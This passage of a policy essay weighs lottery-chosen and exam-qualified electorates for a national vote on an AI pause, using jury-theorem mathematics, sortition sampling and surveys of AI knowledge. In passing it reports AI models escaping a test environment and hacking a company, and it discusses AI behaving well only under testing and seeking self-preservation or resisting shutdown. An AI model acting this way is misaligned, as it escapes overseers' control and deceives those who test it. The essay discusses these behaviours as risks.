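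The philosopher Filimon Peonidis argues more generally in *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* that the lottery conflicts with rule by the people, understood as equally valuable and fully participating members of a self-governing community. This seems right as a description, since someone with a 1 in 6,700 chance of ever voting is not participating fully. López-Guerra's general answer to such charges is that they beg the question, because calling the lottery undemocratic does not explain why adopting it would be wrong. Flanders thinks López-Guerra also begs the question when he defends the loss of votes by promising better decisions. If a decision is better partly because many people took part in it, shrinking the electorate makes it worse in that respect.

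Flanders also worries that people would lose something they already have. López-Guerra replies that they could still write articles, lobby or stand for office, but Flanders doubts that most people would have much influence that way. A lottery for a single vote on an AI pause would take away less. The United States does not hold national referendums, so Americans have no direct vote on the question to lose, and they would still elect Congress and the president. Vandamme (2024), in *Democracy without elections and the value of political parties*, observes that many objections to sortition fail when it supplements elections rather than replacing them. People would still lose something if the result bound the government, because Congress could not overturn it and the citizens who elected Congress would have less say over AI than before.

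### Selecting competent voters or training them

Brennan likes the idea of the lottery but doubts that it would work. He says most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester of study, so a couple of days of deliberation will not teach ordinary voters the social science they need. He thinks it is easier to select people who are already competent than to train people who are not.

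López-Guerra answers that competence is a threshold that depends on the task. A mathematician at MIT is no more competent to add single-digit numbers than anyone else who has learned to add. Voters have to rank a few options, or perhaps only identify the least bad one. This can be hard when the options are very similar, but then a mistake does little harm. He adds that voters are not a country's only protection against bad decisions.

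These reassurances don't carry over well to AI catastrophe. Voters would find it hard to choose between keeping a pause and ending it because experts disagree about the consequences, yet the two options may lead to very different outcomes. A mistake could do enormous harm. The country might have other protections, such as inspections of new models, but a binding vote would be a large part of its defence.

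López-Guerra denies that he is simply asking less of voters than Brennan does. According to Pitkin, his book called for "optimal voting competence", which is more than a bare minimum. The dispute is about what kind of knowledge voters need. A voter might know from the best research what a policy is likely to do, understand why it would have that effect, or even be able to do the research herself. Brennan seems to want voters to understand why. López-Guerra thinks they only need to know the likely effects, because on Brennan's own theory only good outcomes matter. He calls the opposing view the "expertise fallacy", the mistaken belief that people must be experts themselves to use expert advice properly.

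López-Guerra's model is the IGM Economic Experts Panel, a group of economists whom the University of Chicago's business school surveys about policy. In 2017 Republicans in Congress were pushing a tax reform that its supporters said would lead to growth. Only 2% of the panel agreed, weighted by each economist's confidence, and nobody strongly agreed. López-Guerra points out that a voter can absorb this in seconds, and thinks it more useful than knowing all of microeconomics. The figure does not separate the economists who disagreed from those who were unsure, but it gives a voter good reason to doubt the promise of growth, even if she does not understand how taxes affect investment.

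The exam still has one clear advantage, which is that examiners know nearly everyone who passed has learned the material. López-Guerra replies that what matters is how often the electorate as a whole chooses correctly. Even if an exam let through fewer incompetent voters, it would be better only if the difference were large enough to change decisions, and he thinks this is far from clear. That conclusion is reasonable, but it gives no reason to prefer the lottery either. A government could combine the designs by testing pre-voters after the teaching and turning away those who failed, but the demographic objection would then return.

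### Whether a vote on one question needs less time

The law professor Ilya Somin makes a different complaint about time in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can an "enfranchisement lottery" solve the problem of political ignorance?*. He is discussing a version by the philosopher Gary Gutting, in which a national jury of perhaps several thousand people would spend a week or two hearing from candidates and experts. Somin thinks modern government is so large and complex that the jurors could learn about only a small fraction of the issues. The problem would be worse if they also had to vote for Congress, state offices and ballot measures. (He also expects the party in power to slant the teaching.)

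López-Guerra replies that Somin sets the wrong standard, because the lottery only has to do better than other ways of choosing an electorate, not cure political ignorance. This reply is sensible, but a vote on a single question would meet much of Somin's objection anyway. Pre-voters deciding on an AI pause would not need to study schools, taxes or foreign aid, or guess how a candidate might behave in a future crisis. López-Guerra said in his exchange with Sutherland that candidates might be harder to evaluate than policies.

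Even a single question can involve many topics. To decide about the pause, pre-voters would need to hear how companies test for dangerous capabilities, whether the safeguards on the ballot can work, what other countries might do during the pause, and what patients or workers would lose by waiting. A week is far more time than most voters spend on any issue. Whether it is enough depends more on how much the experts can agree on than on the number of topics.

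### When the experts disagree

López-Guerra's method would work very well for some facts about AI. For example, if the ballot made the end of a pause depend on working safeguards, pre-voters could learn in one sentence that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes. They wouldn't need to know anything about computer security to understand this.

The likelihood of a catastrophe is different, because experts' estimates are very far apart. Imagine a panel of fifty experts, half of whom put the risk from ending a pause at 0.1% and half at 20%. The average is about 10%, a figure nobody on the panel believes. The median, or middle estimate, would also be misleading, because it would jump to 0.1% or 20% if a single expert changed sides. Weighting the answers by confidence, as the IGM panel does, would favour the more confident side, even if that side was wrong.

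The organisers could instead tell pre-voters about the split and let them decide how to weigh the two sides. Suppose one pre-voter would accept a risk of up to 5% for the benefits. If she thinks each half of the panel is equally likely to be right, her estimate is the 10% average and she should vote to keep the pause. If she thinks the less worried experts are four times as likely to be right, her estimate is about 4% and she should vote to end it. She has the same facts and values in both cases, so only her trust in each side changes her vote.

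López-Guerra's example of the parent and the neurologists does not help the pre-voter much here. A parent can follow the combined advice of several neurologists when they mostly agree. If half recommend surgery and half say it would kill the child, any sensible parent will ask why they disagree, and the pre-voter would have to do the same when AI experts disagree. One expert might say that training which makes today's systems behave well will also work on more capable ones. Another might say that a more capable system could behave well only while people are testing it. To judge between them, she has to understand something about how training shapes a system's behaviour, which is the causal understanding that Brennan wanted and that López-Guerra said voters could do without.

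So pre-voters would still need some expertise. Jurors often hear expert witnesses who contradict each other, and they can learn to ask useful questions without becoming scientists. A pre-voter could ask whether an expert owns shares in an AI company, whether both sides are estimating the same thing, and whether either side has answered the other's best evidence. These questions would help her discount a bad witness, but they would not help much if both sides were honest and well informed, as many experts who disagree about AI probably are.

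Choosing the panel would also be harder than in economics. López-Guerra can draw his fifty professors at random because universities have already decided who counts as an economics professor. No profession covers AI catastrophe, so the organisers could draw from machine-learning researchers, computer security specialists, professional forecasters or the engineers who build the largest models, and how the panel split would depend on which groups they included.

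None of this favours the exam, because people who passed a test on AI would face the same disagreement. They might understand the arguments better than pre-voters who started from nothing the week before, but they would probably have no chance to question both sides.

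## What mathematical models say about small, informed electorates

A large group of voters can choose correctly even if none of them alone can tell which AI experts are right, because their mistakes cancel out. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this happens. His jury theorem is the main mathematical argument for letting many people decide, and it also shows when fewer people would decide better.

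### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out what the theorem assumes. Voters choose between two options, and one is correct whatever anybody thinks. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, p. The votes are also independent, so learning that one person voted correctly tells you nothing about whether another did. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

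P = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n.

k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Each term gives the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case where they form a majority. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

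Adding voters pushes the majority's probability of being right towards one if each voter's own probability of being right is above one half, and towards zero if it is below one half.

| Accuracy of each voter | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | About a million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 42% | 26% | almost never right |
| 51% | 58% | 74% | almost always right |
| 55% | 84% | over 99% | almost always right |
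| 65% | over 99% | over 99% | almost always right |

A national electorate whose members are right 51% of the time therefore has nothing to gain from an exam or a lottery. Shrinking it helps only if average accuracy is below one half, or if voters share the same errors, which the theorem assumes they do not. (A small committee is different, because adding weaker members can make it less accurate even if all of them are better than a coin toss.)

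Suppose that a fifth of the public would pass an exam on AI, and that these people are right 65% of the time. If everyone else is right 48% of the time, the average is just over 51%, and the whole public would choose correctly without an exam. If everyone else is right 45% of the time, the average falls to 49%, so the whole public would almost always be wrong, while the exam-passers voting alone would almost always be right. In this example, the case for the exam depends on a difference of three percentage points in accuracy among the people who would fail it.

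Porter and Gibbons think most voters are probably less than 50% likely to be right on many important issues, including existential risk. In their book chapter *Jury Theorems* (distinct from the encyclopedia entry of the same title), Dietrich and Spiekermann give a general reason to doubt that such incompetence would last. Anyone who discovered that she was usually wrong could do better by reversing all her judgments. This is a good reply for questions that people answer often and can check afterwards, but a voter on an AI pause would have no record of past answers from which to learn this.

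### What the excluded voters know

Because voters differ in accuracy, one person, one vote is not the most accurate rule. If their errors are independent, the best rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) takes this result from Nitzan and Paroush. A voter who is right 65% of the time gets about three times the weight of one who is right 55% of the time, and a voter who does no better than a coin toss gets none. This is closer to Mill's plural voting than to Brennan's exam, which gives no weight to people who fail even if they are right 55% of the time. But nobody could calculate the weights for a vote on AI, because an exam score is not the same as p.

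Strnad applies the same reasoning to sortition. He writes about online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, but the mathematics also holds for a national electorate. Sortition gives everyone outside the sample a weight of zero. If those people know something useful and their errors are independent, leaving them out makes a correct decision less likely. Strnad assumes that all voters want the correct result and know how reliable their own information is, which makes any voting system look better than it is likely to be in practice.

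The size of the loss depends on how accurate each voter is. If each is right 51% of the time, shrinking the electorate from a million to about a thousand cuts the majority's accuracy from near certainty to 74%. For the majority to be right 99% of the time, each of the thousand would need to be right about 54% of the time. So if errors were independent, the competence-building process would have to raise each pre-voter's accuracy by only three percentage points to offset nearly all of the loss from the draw.

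Pre-voters might also try harder. If everyone else voted by tossing a coin, one voter among 1,001 would decide the result about one time in 40, compared with one time in 12,500 among 100 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in large, anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and put less effort into judging well. Condorcet's formula doesn't account for changes in effort, because it keeps p the same however many people vote.

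### A shared briefing

The teaching that makes pre-voters more accurate also makes their errors less independent, since they all read the same material and hear the same experts. The exam has a milder version of this problem, because candidates would probably study from the same few books.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader. A briefing can take the leader's place. Suppose that 60% of pre-voters follow the briefing, and that the other 40% ignore it and are right 55% of the time. If the briefing is right, 82% of the group votes correctly (all of the followers and 55% of the others). If it is wrong, only 22% do. With a thousand pre-voters, the majority is practically certain to side with the briefing, whether or not it is right. If the briefing is right 80% of the time, so is the majority, and drawing 100,000 people instead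 would not improve on that.

Giving every pre-voter the same briefing can make the group less accurate even as it makes each member more accurate. If the briefing raises the average pre-voter's accuracy from 55% to 70%, organisers who test people one by one will conclude that the teaching worked. Yet the majority of a thousand independent voters at 55% would have been right over 99% of the time. The taught group's majority would be right only 80% of the time, because a group that relies on one source can't be much more accurate than the source. The briefing is valuable if the untaught voters were worse than a coin toss. At 45% accuracy, their majority would almost always have been wrong, so 80% would be a large gain.

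Voters who get no briefing are not independent either. Strnad gives an example with 3,000 voters who are each right about 52.5% of the time. The majority is right 99.7% of the time if they judge independently, but only 52.5% of the time if they all rely on a single internet post, because they then act as one voter. A lottery's briefing should therefore be compared with the news, party leaders and social media that people would otherwise follow. A careful briefing could easily be more reliable, although this depends on who supplies it.

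A source's errors can become the group's errors even if few people follow it. When the source is wrong, only the people who ignore it can be right. If f is the share who follow it and p is the probability that each of the others is right, (1 − f) × p must be more than one half for the majority to be right. So f must be below 1 − 1/(2p), the limit given in Dietrich and Spiekermann's chapter. When the others are right 55% of the time, the limit is about 9%, which is lower than the share of people a week of teaching is meant to influence. When they are right 75% of the time, it is one third.

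A briefing that recommended no vote and contained only facts would still mislead most pre-voters together if the best available facts happened to be misleading. The encyclopedia entry describes a more realistic version of the jury theorem that allows for this. In that version, even an enormous group is right only when the shared evidence points the right way, and half the time when it points neither way.

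Discussion among pre-voters could help or hurt. According to Strnad, if only one piece of information spreads easily, it drowns out everything else, but if people manage to share all they know, each of them can make the best possible decision. Organisers could also divide the pre-voters into three equal groups and give each a separately prepared briefing. If each briefing were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the combined vote would be right about 90% of the time. But three teams of AI experts would mostly read the same studies, so their briefings would often be wrong at the same time.

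### Sampling error and refusals

Random selection adds its own error, which is larger in smaller samples. If 52% of the public wants to keep the AI pause, a random sample of 500 people would have the opposite majority about 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for a sample of 1,000. For a sample of 40, the figure would be about 40% if a coin flip settled ties. These figures come from Condorcet's formula with p set at 0.52. A "wrong" majority here means one that differs from the public's, so if the public was mistaken, an unrepresentative sample might be right by luck.

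Matching the sample to the population can help very little. If 57% of women and 47% of men back the pause, drawing exactly 250 of each would leave the 18% almost unchanged, because sex is a weak predictor of how someone will vote. Larger samples help more, but halving the typical error takes four times as many people.

These figures assume that everyone who is drawn agrees to serve. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) explains that organisers of real citizens' assemblies instead invite a large random sample, and a computer program draws the final panel from those who volunteer. The program follows quotas, for example that exactly 50 of 100 members must be women and that 20 to 23 must have a college degree.

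Small differences in willingness to serve can reverse a close vote. Suppose that 10% of the people who want to end the pause accept the invitation, but only 8% of those who want to keep it do. Although 52% of the public supports the pause, only about 46% of the volunteers do. A panel of 500 drawn from these volunteers would have a majority against the pause about 95% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for a panel of 40. The larger panel does worse because a larger sample reduces random error without correcting the bias in the pool, which makes the reversal more certain.

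De Azevedo and Gölz designed a program that gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of selection. It could handle 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried it on. When they removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, its panels still met them by chance more often than panels from the programs now in wide use. This should give fairer representation to groups that the organisers forgot to list, but no program can select people who never volunteered. A quota for opinions about AI would address the problem more directly, but it would also give people a reason to lie about their opinions to get a place.

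Refusals can lower the group's accuracy as well as distort its mix of opinions. Strnad points out that people with more expertise may be less willing to spend the time, even if they would have cast an informed vote in an ordinary election. An AI engineer with a demanding job might well be one of them. The lottery would then start with a group that knew less than the public, and part of the teaching would only bring the group up to the public's level.

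### Diverse groups and able groups

Another argument for random groups concerns solving problems together rather than voting. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed to have shown that "diversity trumps ability", using a theorem and a computer simulation. The mathematician Thompson describes and criticises both in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*

The simulation has 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest. Each problem-solver is one of 6,840 possible rules, made up of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It looks ahead by each step in turn, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to an improvement. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best rules with a team of ten picked at random, and the random team did better. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives the usual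 explanation, which is that the best rules tend to resemble each other and so get stuck in the same places, while a mixed group explores more of the possibilities.

The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best point, but that wherever one gets stuck short of it, some other solver can make progress. It also allows any number of copies of each solver. Thompson argues that these assumptions make the conclusion trivial. A team of fifty picked at random from six solvers, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include all six, which by assumption always succeed together. If 10,000 are picked the same way and only the best fifty are kept, those will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random team wins, but real people don't come in identical copies, so the result has no bearing on how to choose among them.

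Thompson also repeated the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, which suggests randomness was helping more than diversity. Others have defended the simulation against her, and Romaniega (2023) answers them in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* by proving a similar theorem without the copies, in which ability beats diversity. His main target is the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses Hong and Page's result to defend democracy. He thinks applying the mathematics properly would support a form of epistocracy instead, though he accepts that diversity is one useful factor among others.

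The critics are right about the theorem, but the more modest point that similar experts overlook similar things survives their criticism. It is a reason to worry about an exam that mostly passed people with the same training. The point matters more for writing the ballot than for voting, because Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone recognises an improvement as soon as somebody finds it. This is roughly true when a group looks for gaps in a list of AI safeguards, since one member can point out a way around a safeguard and the others can check it. It is not true when voters choose between keeping and ending a pause, because nobody can demonstrate the right answer.

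Results on harder choices are mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulates choices between two options and finds that conditions determine whether diversity or ability matters more. A vote on AI catastrophe is a complex problem whose correct answer is hard to demonstrate, and *The more the merrier?*, an experiment on group size, suggests that large groups may not be preferable for such problems.

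### Accuracy and error for an event without precedent

All of these models require a value for p. If p is 55%, a voter would be right in about 55 of 100 similar decisions, but no country has made 100 decisions about AI catastrophe, or even one whose result is known. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply to a general version of this worry that nobody needs the exact figure, only some assurance that it is above one half. We lack that assurance for AI, because no available evidence could distinguish a p of 49% from a p of 51%, and the table gives opposite results for the two.

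Events after the vote might not show whether voters chose correctly either. If ending the pause carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, no catastrophe would follow 19 times out of 20, even if 5% was far too high a risk to take. Unless voters agree on how much risk is acceptable, there may be no single correct option, and the theorem assumes there is one.

Voters can also have high average accuracy and still usually be wrong in the cases that matter most. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that one option is often easier to recognise as correct than the other. Suppose that ending the pause would be safe in nine cases out of ten, and that voters are right 90% of the time in those cases. When ending it would be dangerous, they are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a dangerous system behaves well in tests. Their average accuracy is 85%, but a large electorate of such voters would almost always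 end the pause, whether or not it was safe.

Condorcet's formula counts ending a pause too early and keeping it too long as equally bad mistakes, though the first might kill everyone and the second might delay new medicines by some years. If a country considers the first mistake 99 times as bad as the second, it should end the pause only if the chance of danger is below 1%. Suppose that chance was 10% before the vote, and the electorate is right 80% of the time whether or not there is danger. A vote to end the pause then lowers the chance of danger to about 2.7%. This is still above 1%, so the country should keep the pause even though the voters are very probably right.

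A government could try to allow for this by requiring a two-thirds majority to end the pause. That would protect against a narrow result produced by chance, but not against a shared mistake. In the briefing example, if the briefing wrongly presented ending the pause as safe, 78% of the pre-voters would vote to end it.

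## What an exam on AI catastrophe would contain

Nobody can measure how often a citizen is right about AI catastrophe, so examiners would have to test knowledge instead and hope that citizens who know more also judge better. The sources Brennan suggested for his exam, such as the US citizenship test, contain no questions about AI, so somebody would have to write them.

### Five kinds of question

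For the example vote on an AI pause, the exam could cover five subjects. The table gives two possible questions on each and shows whether experts agree on the answer.

| Subject | Sample question | Agreed answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems are built | How does a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce its answers? | Yes: from patterns it has learned, mostly from text |
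| | Can today's training methods produce an AI that outdoes the best human scientists? | No |
| What current systems can do | Have AI models ever broken out of a test environment and hacked another company? | Yes: OpenAI's models did so in July 2026 |
| | What share of the hardest FrontierMath problems can the best AI system solve? | Yes, but it changes quickly |
| Loss of control | What does "instrumental convergence" mean? | Yes: AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on |
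| | Will very advanced AI systems try to preserve themselves? | No |
| Policy and institutions | Does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence force companies to accept audits? | Yes: it does not, because its commitments are voluntary |
| | Would a pause in one country make the world safer if other countries kept training? | No |
| Reasoning with probabilities | One AI system in ten is dangerous. A test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If it flags a system, how likely is that system to be dangerous? | Yes: 50% |
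| | How likely is AI to wipe out humanity this century? | No |

Examiners could fairly mark only questions with agreed answers, but the disputed questions have more bearing on how to vote. An exam could get around this by asking what each side argues. For example, it could ask why some researchers doubt that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. The expected answer would be that these researchers think AI will remain a tool without goals of its own, and citizens could give that answer without agreeing with it. The questions would have to cover both sides. The term "instrumental convergence" comes from people who worry about AI, and an exam full of such terms would be easiest for them.

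The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, could serve as a syllabus. Examiners might also ask for forecasts and score them later, although this would test judgment more than knowledge.

### Facts and acceptable risk

A simple rule separates the facts from the question of how much risk to accept. A country should permit further training if

p × L < B.

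p is the probability that permitting it causes a catastrophe, L is how bad the catastrophe would be, and B is the benefit of going ahead. Suppose a voter thinks the catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as the benefit is good. She should permit training only if p is below 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Her neighbour is ill and hopes for new medicines, so he puts the ratio at 20 and should permit training at any risk below 5%. If both of them estimate the risk at 2%, they should vote differently, and neither has made a mistake.

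An exam could ask what the rule implies for given numbers and check whether people use the extra risk rather than the total. If the chance of a catastrophe is 3% during a pause, because other countries keep developing AI, and 5% without one, then the extra risk, p, is two percentage points. But examiners could not mark a ratio of 200 or 20 as wrong, because the ratio expresses a person's values. They also could not require anyone to accept the rule, since a person might think that companies have no right to gamble with other people's lives, whatever the benefit.

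Even p can be hard to ask about. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability poorly describes a risk about which people know so little. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But you know of only one star among all six sides, which gives what Lohn calls a belief of 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, which gives a plausibility of 4/6. The right answer to a question about this die could therefore be 1/6, 1/3 or 4/6, depending on the wording.

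Lohn applies the same idea to an expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, with nothing left unknown. Or she might be almost completely ignorant, with 0.1% certainty that it will happen, 0.3% that it won't and no idea about the rest. Both give 25% because the ratio is the same. Citizens would benefit from understanding this, but they still have to vote yes or no. The voter with a limit of 0.5% needs one number to compare with it, and Lohn's measures give two. The ignorant expert's belief of 0.1% would permit training, but her plausibility of 99.7% would forbid it.

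### What AI experts know about loss of control

Many people who work on AI would struggle with the questions on loss of control. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people to take a survey, and 111 responded. They had all taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Most invitations went to authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were AI safety researchers and 8% did something else. These percentages are consistent with a group of 86 people, so some respondents probably did not state their job. The safety researchers' average scores are all consistent with a group of seven, so one or two unusual people could have changed them a lot.

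Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". For each concept, the table shows the percentage who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Concept | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (making AI pursue human values) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
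| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a theory of learning from examples) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (models of many linked variables) | 41% | 44% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21%. According to the results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had heard only the name. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true figure is higher if anyone had heard only the name.

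Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 35% thought that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

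The people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

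Field did not test anyone, so the survey's results depend on how honestly and accurately people rated themselves. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers' ratings of their own AI literacy do not match objective measures. Experts may judge themselves more accurately than teachers do, but an exam could still produce different results from Field's survey.

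### Whether knowledge leads to concern

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they have not read the research. Someone who learns why an AI might resist being switched off may stop thinking that the off switch solves the problem. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it. A person's job might explain both the knowledge and the worry, since safety researchers learn these concepts at work and probably chose the work because they were worried. Even seven safety researchers could account for part of such a weak correlation.

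The survey included an experiment that could in principle separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Two were about advanced AI: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general. The baseline was a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

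This is only weak evidence that knowledge has no effect. The readings took less than five minutes, far less than it takes to learn a subject. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

The link between familiarity and concern doesn't appear in every survey. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates of the risk as people who had heard little. But the median estimate was already about 50%, and an event with that title probably attracts worried people whether or not they have studied the subject. This could hide a link that exists in the wider public.

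If learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, questions about safety concepts would select people who have understood something that others missed. But if people study the subject because they are concerned, the same questions would mostly select those who were already worried, and the exam would test opinion while appearing to test knowledge.

### Two exams for the same 100 people

Field's figures can show how far the choice of subject might change an electorate. Imagine 100 AI experts with the same mix of jobs as Field's respondents: 66 academics, 9 safety researchers and 25 people in industry or other work. One exam asks about instrumental convergence, and the other asks about empirical risk minimisation. The calculation makes the following assumptions:

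1. Everyone who claims to know at least a little about a concept passes, and everyone else fails.
2. All nine safety researchers know instrumental convergence.
3. Safety researchers and the 25 people in industry or other work pass the machine-learning exam at the same rate.
4. People who pass have the same views, on average, as everyone else in their job.
5. People in other work have the same views as people in industry.

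| | Everyone | Pass the safety exam | Pass the machine-learning exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 66 | 20 | 49 |
| Safety researchers | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Industry and other work | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 57 |
| Average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.92 | 3.24 |

The number of academics who pass comes from the share who knew each concept. Of the 66 academics, 30% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, so 20 pass. Among all respondents, 37% did, so the other 17 people who pass must have other jobs. The same method gives 49 academics and 8 others for the machine-learning exam. The last row combines these numbers with the average views that Field reports for each job.

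Safety researchers make up 24% of those who pass the safety exam but about 4% of those who pass the other one. A score of 3 is neutral, so those who pass the safety exam lean slightly towards taking catastrophic risks seriously, while those who pass the other exam lean slightly towards thinking them overstated. This modest difference could decide a close vote.

This result depends heavily on the second assumption. If only five of the nine safety researchers knew the concept, the first average would be 3.14, and both electorates would lean the same way. The fourth assumption probably makes the gap too small, because people who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated. The choice of question within one subject also matters. A question on Markov random fields would pass 37 academics and 22 others, close to the original mix, while one on logistic regression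 would exclude only two people.

### Who would pass among the public

*What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (Sidoti and Vogels 2023) reports a May 2023 survey that asked 5,101 US adults nine multiple-choice questions. One asked how large language models such as ChatGPT produce answers. 32% answered it correctly, and 53% said they were not sure. Among college graduates, 49% answered correctly, compared with 17% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

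More recent figures measure how much people say they have heard about AI, not how much they know. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 48% said they had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022.

| Group | Knew how language models work (2023) | Had heard a lot about AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 41% | 55% |
| Women | 23% | 41% |
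| Aged 18–29 | 45% | 61% |
| Aged 65 and over | 15% | 36% |
| White | 32% | 46% |
| Black | 22% | 48% |
| Hispanic | 32% | 47% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 46% | 68% |

Black and white Americans were about equally likely to say they had heard a lot about AI, but black Americans had been less likely to answer the earlier question correctly. The gap in knowledge may have narrowed in the three years between the surveys, but self-reports can also mislead. In a Dutch test by the private company Conclusion, *The Netherlands fails the AI language test*, more than two-thirds of people claimed at least basic AI proficiency, but only 20% knew what a large language model (LLM) was.

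These gaps give the demographic objection some force. If equal numbers of men and women took an exam consisting only of the 2023 question on language models, 64% of those who passed would be men. But the effect on a vote might be small. Gottfried and colleagues found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. If the people who passed had typical views for their sex, about 62% of an electorate that was 64% male would think so, compared with 63% of an electorate with equal numbers of men and women.

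Education and income might add to this effect. In a survey of 3,270 German adults, *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* found more anxiety about AI among women and among people with less education. A review of earlier research, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that younger, male and more educated people tend to be more positive about AI. In the February 2026 survey, 33% of upper-income Americans expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 40% of those on lower incomes. An exam that favoured educated and wealthy people would probably produce a somewhat less worried electorate, unless its questions also attracted people who had studied the dangers.

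Examiners could look for questions with smaller gaps. In 2023, 22% of men and 20% of women correctly answered a question about whether US law bars websites from collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent. But a question this hard would exclude most people. Gaps may also be smaller among people of similar age and education. In *AI Everywhere, Literacy Nowhere*, Miller, Finney and colleagues (2026) tested 3,709 new college students on generative AI. The students averaged 63% correct, with negligible differences by gender or main subject.

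Surveys of the public do not clearly show the pattern Field found, in which people who know more are more concerned. Among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to affect society negatively and 20% positively. Among those who had heard a little, the figures were 41% and 13%. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more open to it because they are more likely to see it as magical. Differences in how much people feared its impact on humanity did not explain this. Neither result directly contradicts Field, since a person can like using a chatbot and still fear that later systems will escape human control.

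The form of a question can matter as much as its topic. In a study of 139 students, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), computing and data students scored higher than others on explicit awareness of AI risks. When the students instead rated the risks in concrete scenarios, their ratings did not differ significantly by field of study.

### Estimating what an informed public would want

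Brennan's simulated oracle uses everyone's votes, test scores and personal details to estimate how the same people would have voted if they had known all the answers. His outline in The National Interest proposes publishing the data so that any statistician could check the result. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, defends a similar system but does not consider it a form of epistocracy, because everyone keeps the vote.

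The method comes from research on whether ignorance changes public opinion. In its simplest form, the statisticians fit an equation such as

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × K + c × D.

q is the probability that a person supports an option, K is her test score, and D stands for details such as her age, sex and income. The survey data supply the values of a, b and c. The statisticians then raise K to the maximum for everyone, leave D unchanged and average the new probabilities. A fuller version lets knowledge have a different effect in each group.

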